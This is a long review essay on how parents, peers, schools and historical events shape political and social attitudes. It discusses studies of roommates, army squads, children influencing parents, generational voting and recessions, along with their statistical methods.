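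Suppose half the students at a university are liberal and half are conservative, and four in five choose a friend from their own side. Friends would then agree 80% of the time and strangers 50%, even if no one changed a friend's mind. Social scientists call this selection. Friends also hear the same lectures and live through the same campus events, which can move them in the same direction without either influencing the other.

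Neighbourhoods raise the same problem. A churchgoing couple may move to a district where most families go to church. If their daughter grows up religious, the cause could be how they raised her, the genes she inherited from them, or the friends she made in the district they chose.

Researchers can avoid selection when an institution assigns people to each other, as universities do with roommates and armies do with squads. If the assignment is random, roommates are on average no more alike at the start than any two students. They may still grow alike because of shared circumstances rather than each other's influence, so a careful study compares them with other students who live in similar conditions.

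### Roommates and classmates

In 2009–10, Strother and his colleagues asked 1,641 first-year students at two large American universities to describe themselves as far left, liberal, middle-of-the-road, conservative or far right, once before they arrived and again the following spring (*College roommates influence each other's political ideology*, 2021). According to Ellwood, the universities considered preferences such as room type and smoking when they paired students, so the assignment was only roughly random (*College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time*, 2021).

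About 76% of the students chose the same label both times. Of those who changed, 56% moved to the right and 44% to the left. A student's label in spring depended partly on the label the roommate had chosen before arriving, even after the researchers accounted for the student's own starting point. They called this influence "modest". More than three-quarters of the students whose roommate had a different alignment kept their own label, according to Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates' political views*.

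Accounting for a student's starting point is important because careless answers alone can look like influence. A student who ticks "far left" by mistake will almost certainly have a roommate further to the right, and will seem to move towards that roommate when they answer correctly the second time.

Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2025), in *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, studied students at Sciences Po, a French university that specialises in politics and social science. In August 2013 the university divided about 800 new students into groups of roughly 16, mostly by alphabetical order. The groups spent a week on games and tours of Paris and then disbanded. The following March, the researchers asked students to place themselves on a scale from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). Their main analysis compares more than 52,000 pairs drawn from 331 students.

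The average gap between two students was 1.93 points. Having been in the same group reduced it by 0.16 points, or 8%, and made the two students 17 percentage points more likely to be friends. If the groups changed opinions only by creating friendships, the effect of a friendship follows by division:

effect of friendship = 0.16 / 0.17 ≈ 0.9 points

Out of every 100 pairs in the same group, about 17 became friends who otherwise would not have. In the final version, published in 2026, Algan and colleagues put the effect of friendship at 44% of the average gap. This estimate rests on the assumption that the whole change came from those 17 pairs, so it is too high if group members who never became friends also influenced each other. The 8% figure doesn't depend on this assumption.

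Friendship mainly affected students who already held similar views when they arrived. These friends tended to join the same political associations, which probably kept their views close. Friendship did not significantly narrow the gap between students who had started far apart, so the study offers little evidence that friends convert each other.

The students as a whole also moved closer together. The average gap between any two of them was 2.19 points before they arrived, and it fell by more than the 0.16 points that came from sharing a group. But the students reported their earlier views from memory. They were also unusually political, with 54% saying they were very interested in politics, compared with 11% of French people aged 18 to 25.

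Classmates' interest in politics may matter more than which side they are on. *The political influence of peer groups* (Campos, Hargreaves Heap and Leite Lopez de Leon, 2017) found that classmates' political engagement affected a student's political identification, but found no evidence that classmates' own identification did. *Peers' influence on political choices* uses the random assignment of first-year students to classes at Brazil's largest university, and reports that politically involved classmates increased students' participation and knowledge and moved their views towards the centre. The two papers may describe the same students, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

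### Mixed squads in the Norwegian army

Attitudes to women changed more in a Norwegian experiment, but the change did not last. Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021), in *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, randomly assigned female recruits to some squads but not others, so some men lived and worked with women for eight weeks of boot camp. About 500 recruits took part, according to ScienceNordic's *Researchers conducted a gender equality experiment on 500 recruits*.

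In a 2018 version of their paper, Dahl and colleagues found that men in mixed squads were 14 percentage points more likely than men in all-male squads to think that mixed teams perform as well as or better than single-sex teams. They were also 8 points more likely to think that men and women should share housework equally, and 14 points more likely to not completely reject feminine traits. Six months later, these differences had disappeared. Men from mixed squads also did not go on to choose fields of study, occupations or workplaces with more women. Dahl and colleagues concluded that such effects are unlikely to last without continued intensive contact.

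Peers may also have influenced which side West Point cadets took in the American Civil War. *Peer Influence on West Point Cadets' Civil War Allegiances* (2025) relates cadets' allegiances to the share of their peers who came from states without slavery. The relationship was weaker for cadets from counties where enslaved people made up more of the population, which suggests that peers had less influence when a cadet's home county had more at stake.

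### Harris's case against parents

The psychologist Judith Rich Harris argued that parents have no important long-term effect on their children's personalities, and that children's groups have most of the influence usually credited to parents. *Where Is the Child's Environment?* (Harris, 1995) begins with twin and adoption studies, which found that adoptive siblings who grow up together don't resemble each other in personality as adults. Genes account for 40% to 50% of the differences in adult personality, and shared homes for 0% to 10% in most studies.

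Parents might still matter if they treated each child differently. Harris replied that birth order is a good test of this, because parents reliably treat firstborn and later-born children differently. But birth order has no consistent effect on adult personality. She concluded that the important influences must lie outside the home.

Her theory holds that children learn separately how to behave at home and elsewhere, and that outside the home they take on the norms of the group they identify with. For example, immigrants' children speak their parents' language at home and the local one with friends. In Hawaii in the early 1900s, the children of plantation workers from many countries developed a full language of their own, although their parents shared only a rudimentary one.

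Harris thought parents' culture still mattered, because children bring habits from home and a group keeps the habits that most of its members share. A generation of parents can therefore pass its culture to a generation of children, even if no single parent has much influence. She claimed that children would become the same sort of adults if we left them in their homes, schools and neighbourhoods but "switched all the parents around".

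If this claim holds for values, children should resemble their own parents no more than they resemble their friends' parents, apart from the effect of genes. Some evidence fits this prediction. Swiss and German children's priorities among basic values were hardly closer to their parents' than to those of adults in their country generally. Simons and colleagues found that attitudes to minorities were closer to the norms of peers than to those of parents.

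Party and religion fit the claim much less well. Americans with one Catholic and one Protestant parent more often take the mother's religion than the father's, which neither genes nor neighbourhoods can easily explain. Willoughby and colleagues' evidence that upbringing affects political orientation even after 30 also counts against the claim, but less decisively, because adoptive parents choose the child's neighbourhood and school as well as raising the child.

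Harris argues from the home's lack of effect on personality, a starting point that is also weaker for values. Among German twins, shared surroundings explained much more of the differences in authoritarianism than they usually do for personality. Those surroundings include friends as well as parents, so this does not refute her, but it means the home's lack of effect does not carry over to values.

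The random-assignment studies do not test Harris's theory directly either. Their participants are mostly about 18 or older, while she emphasised childhood and adolescent groups. She also held that groups, not pairs, pass on culture, while the Sciences Po researchers attribute their effect to friendships between pairs. In the interview *Children Don't Do Things Half Way*, she said that her theory of personality development was "still largely untested". She was more confident that groups explain how children learn the ordinary behaviour of their society, and the evidence on language supports her there.

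### Do schools and universities change values?

Schools can teach a subject to every student without much effect on their values. Colombia made courses on its 1991 constitution mandatory in high schools. *Institutions, Education, and Religious Change* (2026) estimates the courses' effect on people who were 16 or younger in 1994 and had attended high school, using surveys from 2015 to 2021. They were 0.04 points further left on a ten-point left-right scale than otherwise expected, with a standard error of 0.05, so the difference could easily be chance. There was no clear effect on religious attendance either. The study covers only one set of courses, and an earlier effect could have faded by the time of the surveys, about two decades later.

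University graduates tend to be more liberal than other people, but this could be because liberal teenagers are more likely to go to university. *Gender differential effect of college on political orientation* describes studies that tried to separate this explanation from the effect of university itself. Some found that students became more liberal at college. Others found no effect on political identification, or only modest shifts after accounting for how students differed beforehand.

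Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, tested whether professors influence their students' party affiliation. They linked voter records to salary records at 33 state universities and found that faculty leaned Democratic, especially in the humanities and social sciences. They then examined transcripts from one of these universities. Because students tend to choose instructors who share their politics, the study relied on more or less random variation in who taught a course each term. For example, a Democrat might teach introductory economics in the autumn and a Republican in the spring. The researchers found that the instructor's party had no effect on the student's.

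Yet students in every major became more liberal. The College Fix's *Peers, not professors, push students left politically* reports that the share who identified as liberal rose from 61% to 69% by graduation. Baum and colleagues consider peers a much more likely explanation than professors, but the effect they measured for liberal classmates was only about half a percent, so most of the eight-point rise has no measured cause. It might come from friends outside class, growing older, or events that changed the views of all young people at the time, and a study of students alone cannot rule out the last two.

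Corey DeAngelis of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told The College Fix that students who influence their peers had probably learned from professors first. Comparing instructors cannot test this claim, because every student at the university was surrounded by mostly liberal faculty. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that professors might have more effect on a campus with a wider range of views.

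These findings also differ from Strother's, whose students moved slightly to the right, with the liberal and far-left share falling from 47% to 44%. But he followed them for only one year, more than a decade earlier. Together, the two results suggest that the direction in which a university moves its students depends on the period and the people there.

### Social media and chatbots

Researchers disagree about how much social media contribute to political polarisation. Algan and colleagues point out that hearing mostly from like-minded people does not necessarily change anyone's opinions, so evidence that such bubbles exist does not show what effect they have.

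The same caution applies to chatbots. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put 46 policy questions to a range of models, telling them to answer as voters. All of them fell on the Democratic side. The most liberal, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat, while the most conservative, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. These figures describe the models' answers to a survey. Measuring the models' influence on young people would require comparing the views of those who use them with those of similar people who don't.

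### How parents and peers compare

Voting allows a fairly direct comparison of roommates and parents. At Florida State University, a roommate seemed to matter about as much as a parent after only a few months. In 2016, 73% of first-year students whose randomly assigned roommate voted also voted themselves, compared with 61% of those whose roommate did not. Turnout was 73% among students whose parents had voted in all four national elections from 2008 to 2014, and 64% among those whose parents had voted in none. Two years later, the gaps were 11 points for roommates and 10 for parents, and by 2020 both had nearly disappeared.

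That probably overstates the roommates' influence, since students chose their hall and type of room, and similar students may have chosen alike. Compared with other students of the same sex in the same kind of room and hall, roommates in 2016 matched each other only 3 percentage points more often than expected by chance, and with 225 pairs this difference could be luck. In 2018 the difference was 5 points and less likely to be luck. The parents' figure also overstates their influence, because wealth and genes make families alike too.

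For political views, the Sciences Po result converts roughly into the correlation used for families. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the average gap between two people is proportional to √(1 − *r*). Members of the same group had a gap of about 1.77 points instead of 1.93, which gives:

√(1 − *r*) = 1.77/1.93, so *r* ≈ .16

At a correlation of .16, two members of a group fall on the same side of the median about 55% of the time. In the 1997 Michigan survey, the parent-child slope for how liberal or conservative people called themselves was .53 when the children were in their late teens. If upbringing accounts for half of this, as it seems to for voting and running for office in Sweden, the parents' share is about .26. That is larger than .16, but the .16 comes from a single week and the friendships that followed, and a teenager belongs to many groups over the years. The two figures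 also come from different countries and very different samples.

Parents clearly matter more than peers for party and church. Peers seem to matter at least as much as parents for language, for whether people vote, and for attitudes to women or minorities, at least while the contact lasts. Both influences fade. The Norwegian recruits' attitudes reverted within six months, while the Michigan children had become less like their parents on party by age 26, though some likeness remained at 50.

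## Children who change their parents' views

Children can also influence their parents. A daughter may persuade her father to share her view of climate change, or a son who has just turned 18 may get his mother to vote. Political scientists call this reverse socialization, or trickle-up socialization. It makes most measures of parent-child similarity harder to interpret, because influence in either direction can produce the same correlation.

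Suppose that parents' and children's views start out unrelated and equally varied. If every child then moves a fifth of the way towards the parent, the correlation between their views rises from 0 to .24. It also rises to .24 if every parent instead moves a fifth of the way towards the child, even though the children have then inherited none of their parents' views.

Some study designs limit the problem. Jennings and colleagues compared the Michigan children's later answers with what their parents had said in 1965, so any influence the children had on their parents after that year could not raise the slope. But the children were already about 18 at the first interview and may have influenced their parents before it. Adoption studies don't remove this influence either, because adopted children can persuade their parents too, so estimates of the effect of "upbringing" may include some of it.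 Whether a standard for AI successors should count influence in both directions is a separate question.

### Climate lessons in North Carolina

The best evidence that children can change their parents' opinions comes from an experiment by Lawson and colleagues (2019), *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents*. They recruited 26 middle school science teachers on the North Carolina coast and randomly chose half to teach a climate curriculum. Those teachers' pupils, aged 10 to 14, did four classroom activities and a local field project, and interviewed a parent about changes in the weather. The lessons involved no other contact with parents.

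Parents and children rated their concern about climate change at the start and end of the school year, on a scale from −8 to +8. Concern rose both in families whose children took the lessons and in the control group. Children who took the lessons gained 2.05 points more than control children, and their parents gained 4.29 points more than control parents. Fathers and conservative parents, who had been the least concerned, gained the most, and daughters influenced their parents more than sons did.

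Oddly, the parents' concern rose about twice as much as that of the children who were supposed to have persuaded them. When Lawson and colleagues held the child's change in concern constant, parents in the taught group still gained 1.57 points more. The interview may have raised parents' concern directly, by making them think about the weather they had seen. Some parents may also have given the answers they thought the school wanted.

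The random assignment was also weaker by the end. Four teachers from the taught group and one from the control group withdrew, citing teaching time lost to Hurricane Matthew, and only about 43% of eligible households took part. The result is good evidence that lessons can reach parents through children, but 4.29 points probably overestimates the effect of a child's own persuasion.

### Kids Voting

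Kids Voting USA is a civics programme that American schools teach during election campaigns. Pupils debate the issues, analyse political advertisements, do homework with their families and encourage people to vote. Michael McDevitt and Steven Chaffee studied it in San Jose, California, in the 1990s. They found that pupils started conversations at home that raised their parents' interest in politics, especially in poorer families. They suggested that parents respond partly to keep the family stable, which is easier when parents and children behave alike.

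*The Civic Bonding of School and Family* (McDevitt, Kiousis and colleagues, 2003) looked for the same effects after the 2002 elections in 559 pairs of parents and high school students in Arizona, Colorado and Florida. The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome rose for each standard deviation increase in the student's exposure to the programme.

| Outcome | Students | Parents |
|---|---|---|
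| Discussing politics with friends | .39 | .18 |
| Attention to election news | .35 | .04 |
| Political knowledge | .15 | .01 |
| Strength of attachment to a party | .15 | .11 |
| Holding strong views | .10 | .18 |

The programme had no detectable effect on whether parents voted. It did lead them to talk more and hold firmer opinions, but this does not mean that they adopted their children's opinions. Attachment to either party counted equally.

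Even these modest effects are uncertain, because McDevitt and colleagues did not assign the programme at random and surveyed families only after the election. They measured exposure by asking students which of ten activities they remembered, including homework with the family and going to vote with a parent. Parents who already cared about politics were probably more willing to join in, although the researchers accounted for how often parents had voted before. *Political socialization in the classroom revisited* (Simon and Merrill, 1998) found slightly higher turnout in areas that used the programme, but those areas may have differed from the others in other ways.

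### Parents of new voters in Denmark

Dahlgaard (2018), in *Trickle-Up Political Socialization*, has much stronger evidence on voting. He compared Danish parents whose child reached voting age shortly before an election with parents whose child reached it shortly after. Nobody plans a birth around an election 18 years later, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. This is a regression discontinuity design, which works as follows:

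1. Plot parents' turnout against the child's age in days on election day.
2. Fit one line for parents whose child is just old enough to vote and another for parents whose child is just too young.
3. Measure the jump between the two lines at the cutoff.

According to official records of who voted in four elections between 2009 and 2015, turnout was about 73% among parents whose child was just too young to vote. It was 2.8 percentage points higher among those whose child could vote, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 3.9. So about one in nine parents who would otherwise have stayed at home voted.

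The effect was about four points for parents who lived with the child, and there was none for those who didn't. Danes vote at a polling place near their home, so parents and children who live apart can't easily go together. Families who live apart may also differ in other ways.

It is less clear that the children persuaded their parents, who may have voted to set an example. Dahlgaard thinks that both the child's influence and the parents' wish to set an example play a part. Turnout rose among parents who had voted before, who may have wanted to pass on the habit, and among parents who had abstained, who may have responded to the child's enthusiasm. The design also leaves out most of what children do at home, because the comparison group includes parents of 17-year-olds who argue about politics every evening but are too young to vote.

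American records show a similar pattern but can't establish the cause. According to Education Week's *Children's Voting Habits Could Influence Their Parents' Political Participation* (2023), mothers whose children voted in the first election they were eligible for were more likely to vote in the next presidential election. The Sandra Day O'Connor Institute (2023), which published the research, linked school, birth and voting records for over 580,000 students and calls the evidence descriptive. The same pattern would appear if something else had made both mother and child more interested in politics.

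### Legislators with daughters

Washington (2008), in *Female Socialization*, reported that among members of the US Congress with the same number of children, each additional daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, particularly on reproductive rights. The comparison works because a child's sex is close to random, although it is less reliable if some couples keep having children until they have a boy.

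Later research has not supported the finding. *Family Ties?* (Costa and colleagues, 2019) described "the limits of fathering daughters" as an influence on congressional behaviour. Other researchers then analysed a larger set of votes from 20 congresses, beginning in 1981, and found that having daughters made no difference to how legislators voted on women's issues. The larger sample is more reliable, so the original result was probably due to chance or specific to its period.

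Even a real daughter effect would not show that children pass their views to their parents. A congressman's daughter might be six years old, or might oppose abortion. Washington's study built on research showing that raising daughters increases sympathy for feminism, and a father could develop that sympathy without hearing a political opinion from his daughter.

### Following Italian families for a year

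Most surveys cannot use a random event such as a birthday, so researchers often question the same parents and children twice and check whether each one's earlier answers predict later changes in the other's. Maratia and Crocetti (2024), in *One way or another…or both*, surveyed 809 Italian adolescents, 545 fathers and 716 mothers in early 2022 and again a year later. They asked how important it was for Italy to support policies for integrating migrants, such as help with family reunion.

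Their method, a cross-lagged panel design, estimates several equations together. Two of them are:

child in 2023 = *a* × child in 2022 + *b* × father in 2022 + *c* × mother in 2022

father in 2023 = *d* × father in 2022 + *e* × child in 2022 + *f* × mother in 2022

Here *b* is the father's influence on the child and *e* is the child's influence on the father. Including each person's own earlier answer is meant to remove the resemblance that already existed.

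The standardised path from father to child was *b* = .19. The paths from mother to child (.06), child to father (.05) and child to mother (.06) did not differ significantly from zero. The father's influence appeared only among adolescents who felt well supported by him.

Critics doubt that such paths measure influence, because a fixed resemblance can produce them too. Suppose that a father and son have settled views that are somewhat alike, perhaps because of shared genes or the same neighbourhood, and that neither ever influences the other. The son's answers still vary from year to year. His answer in 2022 is therefore an imperfect guide to his settled view, and his father's answer adds a little information about it. The father's answer will then help to predict the son's next one. If *r* is the correlation between parent and child, and *s* is the correlation between a person's own answers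 a year apart, the false path leading to that person is:

*r* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *r*²)

With a parent-child correlation of .3, and *s* at .5 for children and .8 for parents, the path from parent to child is .16 and the path from child to parent is .07. Parents appear to have more than twice as much influence only because their answers are steadier. Maratia and Crocetti instead interpret this steadiness as a reason why parents really do influence children more.

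In the Italian data, fathers' and adolescents' answers correlated at .17 in 2022. If fathers' own answers a year apart correlated at .7, which is an assumption, a fixed resemblance between father and child would produce a path of about .05 from child to father without any influence. The researchers found a path of that size, so the children may not have influenced their fathers. The path of .19 from father to child is too large to come from a fixed resemblance alone, which could not produce a path much above .17 even if children's answers were pure noise. But sampling error could account for part of the .19, and some adolescents may have been growing into views that were common around them. Maratia and Crocetti acknowledge that two surveys are not enough to untangle the process. With three or more, researchers could separate each person's usual level from their changes.

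They also found that adolescents influenced left-wing fathers, with a path coefficient of .21, and suggest that such fathers are more open to their children's views. The finding is fragile because only about 290 fathers answered both surveys, and probably fewer than 100 of them were left-wing. The researchers also compared many subgroups, so a few differences would be likely to appear by chance.

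### What passes upward, and for how long

The evidence that children influence their parents is strongest for voting and for concern about a single issue. Personal experience may matter too. Lawson and colleagues cite research on parents' attitudes to sexual orientation after a child comes out, and the case of Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman who changed his mind about climate change because of his son. In McDevitt and colleagues' focus groups in Florida, some students from immigrant families said they explained political news to their parents, and that their parents voted based on the students' research. None of these studies shows parents changing party or religion because of a child.

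Most parents' party loyalties in the Michigan families held steady between 1965 and 1973, so children had little room to change them. Children had more room to change their parents' views on issues, and this could be part of the reason the two generations matched more closely on school prayer in 1982 than in 1965.

If the Italian path estimates for fathers and children are taken at face value, about a fifth of the influence between them runs from child to father (.05 out of .24). Maratia and Crocetti report that most earlier studies that followed families over time also found that parents influence children more than children influence parents. If a fifth were typical, and a parent-child correlation of .30 came entirely from influence, roughly .24 of it would come from parents influencing children. The children's share might be higher on issues where opinion is changing quickly and the young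 change first, and some older people may keep up with new views partly through their children.

Researchers know least about how long the effects last. Lawson and colleagues surveyed parents only until the end of the school year. Dahlgaard studied a single election for each new voter and found no effect where the child had left home. McDevitt and Kiousis (2004), in a progress report on the families from the 2002 elections, described Kids Voting's influence as persistent. But the program had influenced how much parents discussed politics and how firmly they held their opinions, so its influence could last for years without moving them closer to their children's views.

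## Youth as the time when views settle

Parents and friends influence young people one at a time, but a war or a recession can affect everyone growing up in a country. The sociologist Karl Mannheim, in *The Problem of Generation*, argued in the 1920s that people born at the same time form a generation only if they also live in the same part of the world and experience the same events at the same stage of life. An uprising in the capital, for example, may change a student there but not a farm boy of the same age in a remote village.

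Mannheim's idea matters for families only if young people respond to events more strongly than older people do, and if the effects last.

### Three models of how views change with age

Under the model of lasting openness, people revise their views throughout life. Under the impressionable-years model, views change easily in early adulthood, which researchers often put at ages 18 to 25, and change little afterwards. Under the persistence model, people form their basic outlook in childhood and adolescence and then keep it. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) quotes a 1983 description of the persistence model, in which people acquire their dispositions "primarily in the preadult years".

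A panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions several times, can distinguish these models. Suppose that answers have a reliability of .8. If nobody's real views changed, any two surveys would correlate at .80, however many years separated them. Lasting change lowers the correlation, and more so as the gap grows. The table shows what each model predicts under invented rates of change. In the lasting openness model, people's real views correlate at .95 over any two-year period. In the impressionable years model, they correlate at .80 over any two-year period up to age 26 and don't change after that.

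| Model | Ages 20 and 22 | Ages 20 and 40 | Ages 40 and 42 | Ages 40 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting openness | .76 | .48 | .76 | .48 |
| Impressionable years | .64 | .41 | .80 | .80 |
| Persistence from childhood | .80 | .80 | .80 | .80 |

In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested how easily political attitudes change at different ages. According to Giuliano and Spilimbergo's *Growing Up in a Recession* (2009), Krosnick and Alwin used two American panels, one of 1,132 adults from 1956 to 1960 and the other of 1,320 adults from 1972 to 1976, with three interviews each. They split the adults into eight-year age groups, starting with 18 to 25. Attitudes changed most easily in the youngest group, and susceptibility dropped immediately after that age. But the age groups were fairly small, and the analysis could not separate the effect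 of being young from that of belonging to a particular cohort.

Young adults might also change more simply because more happens to them, since many leave home, start work and make new friends. *Opening "Openness to Change"* holds exposure constant by looking at Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, which people of all ages heard about. It still finds young adults more sensitive to the event.

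### Presidents and the voters who grew up under them

Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan’s Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, estimated how much events count at each age. They treated a voter's preference as a running tally of the political events of a lifetime, and fitted the tally to 215,693 survey responses from the presidential elections of 1960 to 2016. It works like this:

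1. For each year, take the president's average approval rating and subtract 50. Reverse the sign if the president is a Democrat, so that a positive number is good for Republicans. Dwight Eisenhower's 71% in 1960 gives +21, and John F. Kennedy's 88% in 1961 gives −38.
2. Multiply each year's number by a weight for the voter's age in that year.
3. Add up the results over the voter's life. A higher total makes a Republican vote more likely.

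Ghitza and colleagues estimated the weights that best explained how people later voted, while allowing for age, sex, race, region and the mood of each election. They avoided the problem of separating age, period and cohort by using a record of what each cohort lived through instead of its year of birth. This works only to the extent that approval ratings capture the events that matter.

The weights given to events are close to zero in early childhood, highest between about 14 and 24, and back to zero at around 60. An event at 18 counts nearly three times as much as one later in life. A Republican president with 60% approval might add 30 points to an 18-year-old's tally and 10 to their father's. By 40, a generation's preferred party is nearly fixed. White voters born in 1952, who grew up under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, have consistently been 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote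 Democratic than those born in 1968, who came of age under Ronald Reagan.

The full model explains 81% of the variation in voting between groups and elections, while a simpler one with only race, region and election year explains 74%. The gain is larger among white voters outside the South, where the share explained rises from 29% to 59%. Events in youth have less than half as strong an effect among minorities as among white voters. Ghitza and colleagues speculate that Black voters' steady support for the Democrats hides any generational pattern, and that many Hispanic and Asian immigrants spent their youth in another country.

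The weight for age 14 comes from the votes of adults, not from interviews with children, so it can't show whether events when those voters were 14 influenced them directly or through their parents.

Differences between young and old voters do not always last. From 1968 to 1980, young Americans voted much more Democratic than their elders, but Kohut (2008), then president of the Pew Research Center, wrote that by 1984 the baby boomers' ideas "were not so different". The age gap may have closed partly because the boomers had been replaced as the youngest voters by people who had grown up with an unpopular Jimmy Carter and a popular Reagan. The boomers also became somewhat less Democratic. In the running tally, about 25 years of mostly pro-Republican events after 1968 gradually cancelled the Democratic lead that white voters born in 1952 had built up as children.

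This history is a reason for caution about today's young voters. Fisher (2025) reports that Americans born from 1973 onwards entered adulthood voting considerably more Democratic than older generations, and calls the present divide unprecedented. Ghitza and colleagues found movement the other way within that group. Among white voters aged 18 to 29, 55% chose Barack Obama in 2008, but 54% chose his Republican opponent in 2012. New voters in 2012 had experienced less of Bill Clinton's popularity and George W. Bush's unpopularity, and more of Obama's middling ratings. White voters born in 1998, who first voted in 2016, also leaned more Republican than those slightly older. Fisher puts everyone born from 1973 onwards in one group, which can easily hide a shift among the youngest.

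It is also uncertain whether the model still works. Auerbach, Ghitza and Gelman (2020) applied it to the Trump years in *A Generational Voting Model for Forecasting the 2020 American Presidential Election*, and the results made them question whether generations remain comparable under extreme polarisation.

### Recessions

Giuliano and Spilimbergo asked whether hard times in youth change what people want from government. They studied regional recessions because a national recession hits a whole cohort at once, which makes its effect hard to separate from the other experiences that cohort shares. Americans born between 1933 and 1936, for example, lived through a regional recession between the ages of 18 and 25 if they were in New England, but not if they were on the Pacific coast. The researchers counted a region as being in recession if its real income per person fell by more than 3.4% in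 a year, which put that year among the worst tenth since 1929.

Among respondents to the General Social Survey, a large American survey, from 1972 to 2010, those who had lived through a regional recession at 18 to 25 were more likely to favour government help for the poor, to think that success depends more on luck than on hard work, and to vote Democratic. A similar analysis of 37 countries gave similar results. Booms do not seem to have the opposite effect, since according to UCLA, people who were young during one did not lean to the right.

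For any one person, the effect on support for redistribution was tiny. A one-standard-deviation increase in the recession measure went with an increase in support of 0.014 standard deviations, about two-thirds of the effect of being unemployed. The effect on political views and voting was larger, about four times that of being unemployed. In some regions and years, mostly those in which many voters had been young during the Great Depression, it accounted for up to 15% of the probability of voting for a Democratic president.

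Recessions before the age of 17 or after 25 mattered little. Those at 26 to 33 had some effect on political views, but it disappeared in a direct comparison with recessions at 18 to 25. The survey recorded only where people had lived at 16, so estimates of their exposure to recessions are less accurate for years further from that age, which could make those years look less important. But results were similar for people who still lived in the same region, and a check that assigned people the recessions of a neighbouring region showed no significant effect. The effect on voting faded as people aged, while the effect on support for redistribution mostly did not.

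### Children taught under the Nazis

Some attitudes may settle earlier. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006, half a century or more after the Nazi regime fell. One question, quoted in *Taught to hate*, their summary for general readers, was whether Jews were trying to exploit their status as victims for financial gain. Germans born in the 1920s and 1930s had much more negative views of Jews than those born before or after. A steady effect of ageing can't explain this pattern, because it would give the oldest people the most extreme views.

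The effect was greatest among people born in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. Schools and youth groups apparently had the most influence where children already encountered the same prejudice, perhaps including at home.

Within the Nazi generation, the 1930s cohort seems to matter most. According to The Durango Herald, Germans born in the 1920s were only slightly more antisemitic than those born in the 1940s. Voth suspected that the most fanatical of the older group had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war, but said he could not prove it. People born in the 1930s were at most 15 when the regime fell, so whatever shaped their views happened well before they were 18. That fits the idea that views persist from childhood better than the idea that they form in the impressionable years. Children can learn hatred from a teacher, but a recession probably matters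 more to someone looking for a first job.

### How often adults change for good

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked at 183 questions that the General Social Survey put to the same adults three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If people merely fluctuate around a settled view, their first answer should predict their third as well as their second does. If they change for good, the second should predict it better. They estimated:

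expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

φ is .5 when views are settled and rises towards 1 when changes last, and β measures how predictable the answers are. For most questions, φ was between .5 and .6. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 questions.

One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two surveys, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. About 129 would have done so by chance alone, so Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, changed for good. By the same measure, lasting change was below 1% on most of the 183 questions and did not exceed 5% on any.

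That way of counting probably gives too low a figure. The other 110 people went back to their first answer. If people who fluctuate are as likely to repeat the new answer as to go back, another 110 repeated it by chance, which leaves 37 who really changed, or about 1.6% in two years. If a different 1.6% changed every two years, about a quarter of the population would have changed for good after thirty years. So lasting change can be common over a lifetime even if it is rare in a short panel.

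The method has other limitations. Random error in the answers pushes φ towards .5, and the constant absorbs any shift by the whole population in one direction, so φ does not measure it.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change during years when prominent politicians were publicly changing their own positions. Support for legal marijuana also rose, but mostly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. Party identification showed lasting change more often than any other political attitude, and at every age. Some habits that involve other people, such as going to church, also changed lastingly. People made lasting changes in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative only up to about age 30. Views on race, gender and family had mostly settled before the survey's youngest respondents turned 18.

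Each of the three models therefore fits some attitudes. Age made a consistent difference for only 22 questions. Younger people made more lasting changes on 14 of them, and older people did on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. The finding on party can be reconciled with Ghitza and colleagues' result that preferences are nearly fixed by 40, because they measured whole cohorts, in which people who switch in opposite directions cancel out.

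Later work has mostly disagreed about how much the small changes add up to. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that the evidence for stability came from short panels. Drawing on six long-running panels, it argues that early life leaves a lasting imprint but people continue to change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* makes the related criticism that researchers have asked whether adults change but neglected how much of the difference between people those changes explain.

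### What this means for parents

Parents seem to give their children a starting point on party, and to some extent on religion, that experiences in early adulthood then change. This fits the early drop in party resemblance among the Michigan families and the ages at which most Americans switch religion. The resemblance that remains lasts for decades. Views on race or gender settle earlier, so parents' influence competes less with adult experiences and more with schools and other children.

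Parents also formed their own views when they were young. If a mother's politics took shape at 20 and her son turns 18 when she is 45, he starts from views that are 25 years old. She will have changed little on most subjects since then, but her view of gay rights may have shifted while he was growing up, so the view she passed on when he was ten might differ from the one she holds when he leaves home.

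Events can also make parents and children alike without any transmission. In Ghitza and colleagues' results, white voters born around 1941 lean Republican because of Eisenhower, and those born around 1968 because of Reagan. Many people in the first group are parents of people in the second. Some of their agreement on party would exist even if they had never discussed politics, because both generations were young under a popular Republican president.

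Parents who pass on a party may not pass on their way of judging new events. Bougher and Lau (2020), in *The Origins of Information Processing Preferences in Politics*, followed 99 American students and one parent of each through a ten-week mock election campaign. Parents and children had little in common in how much they enjoyed complex thinking or how they reached decisions, though they searched for information in somewhat similar ways. The sample was small and included only students whose parents agreed to take part. But if the finding holds more widely, a son who starts out with his mother's party could draw a different conclusion than she does from the same scandal or recession.

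## Why families and whole populations can give different answers

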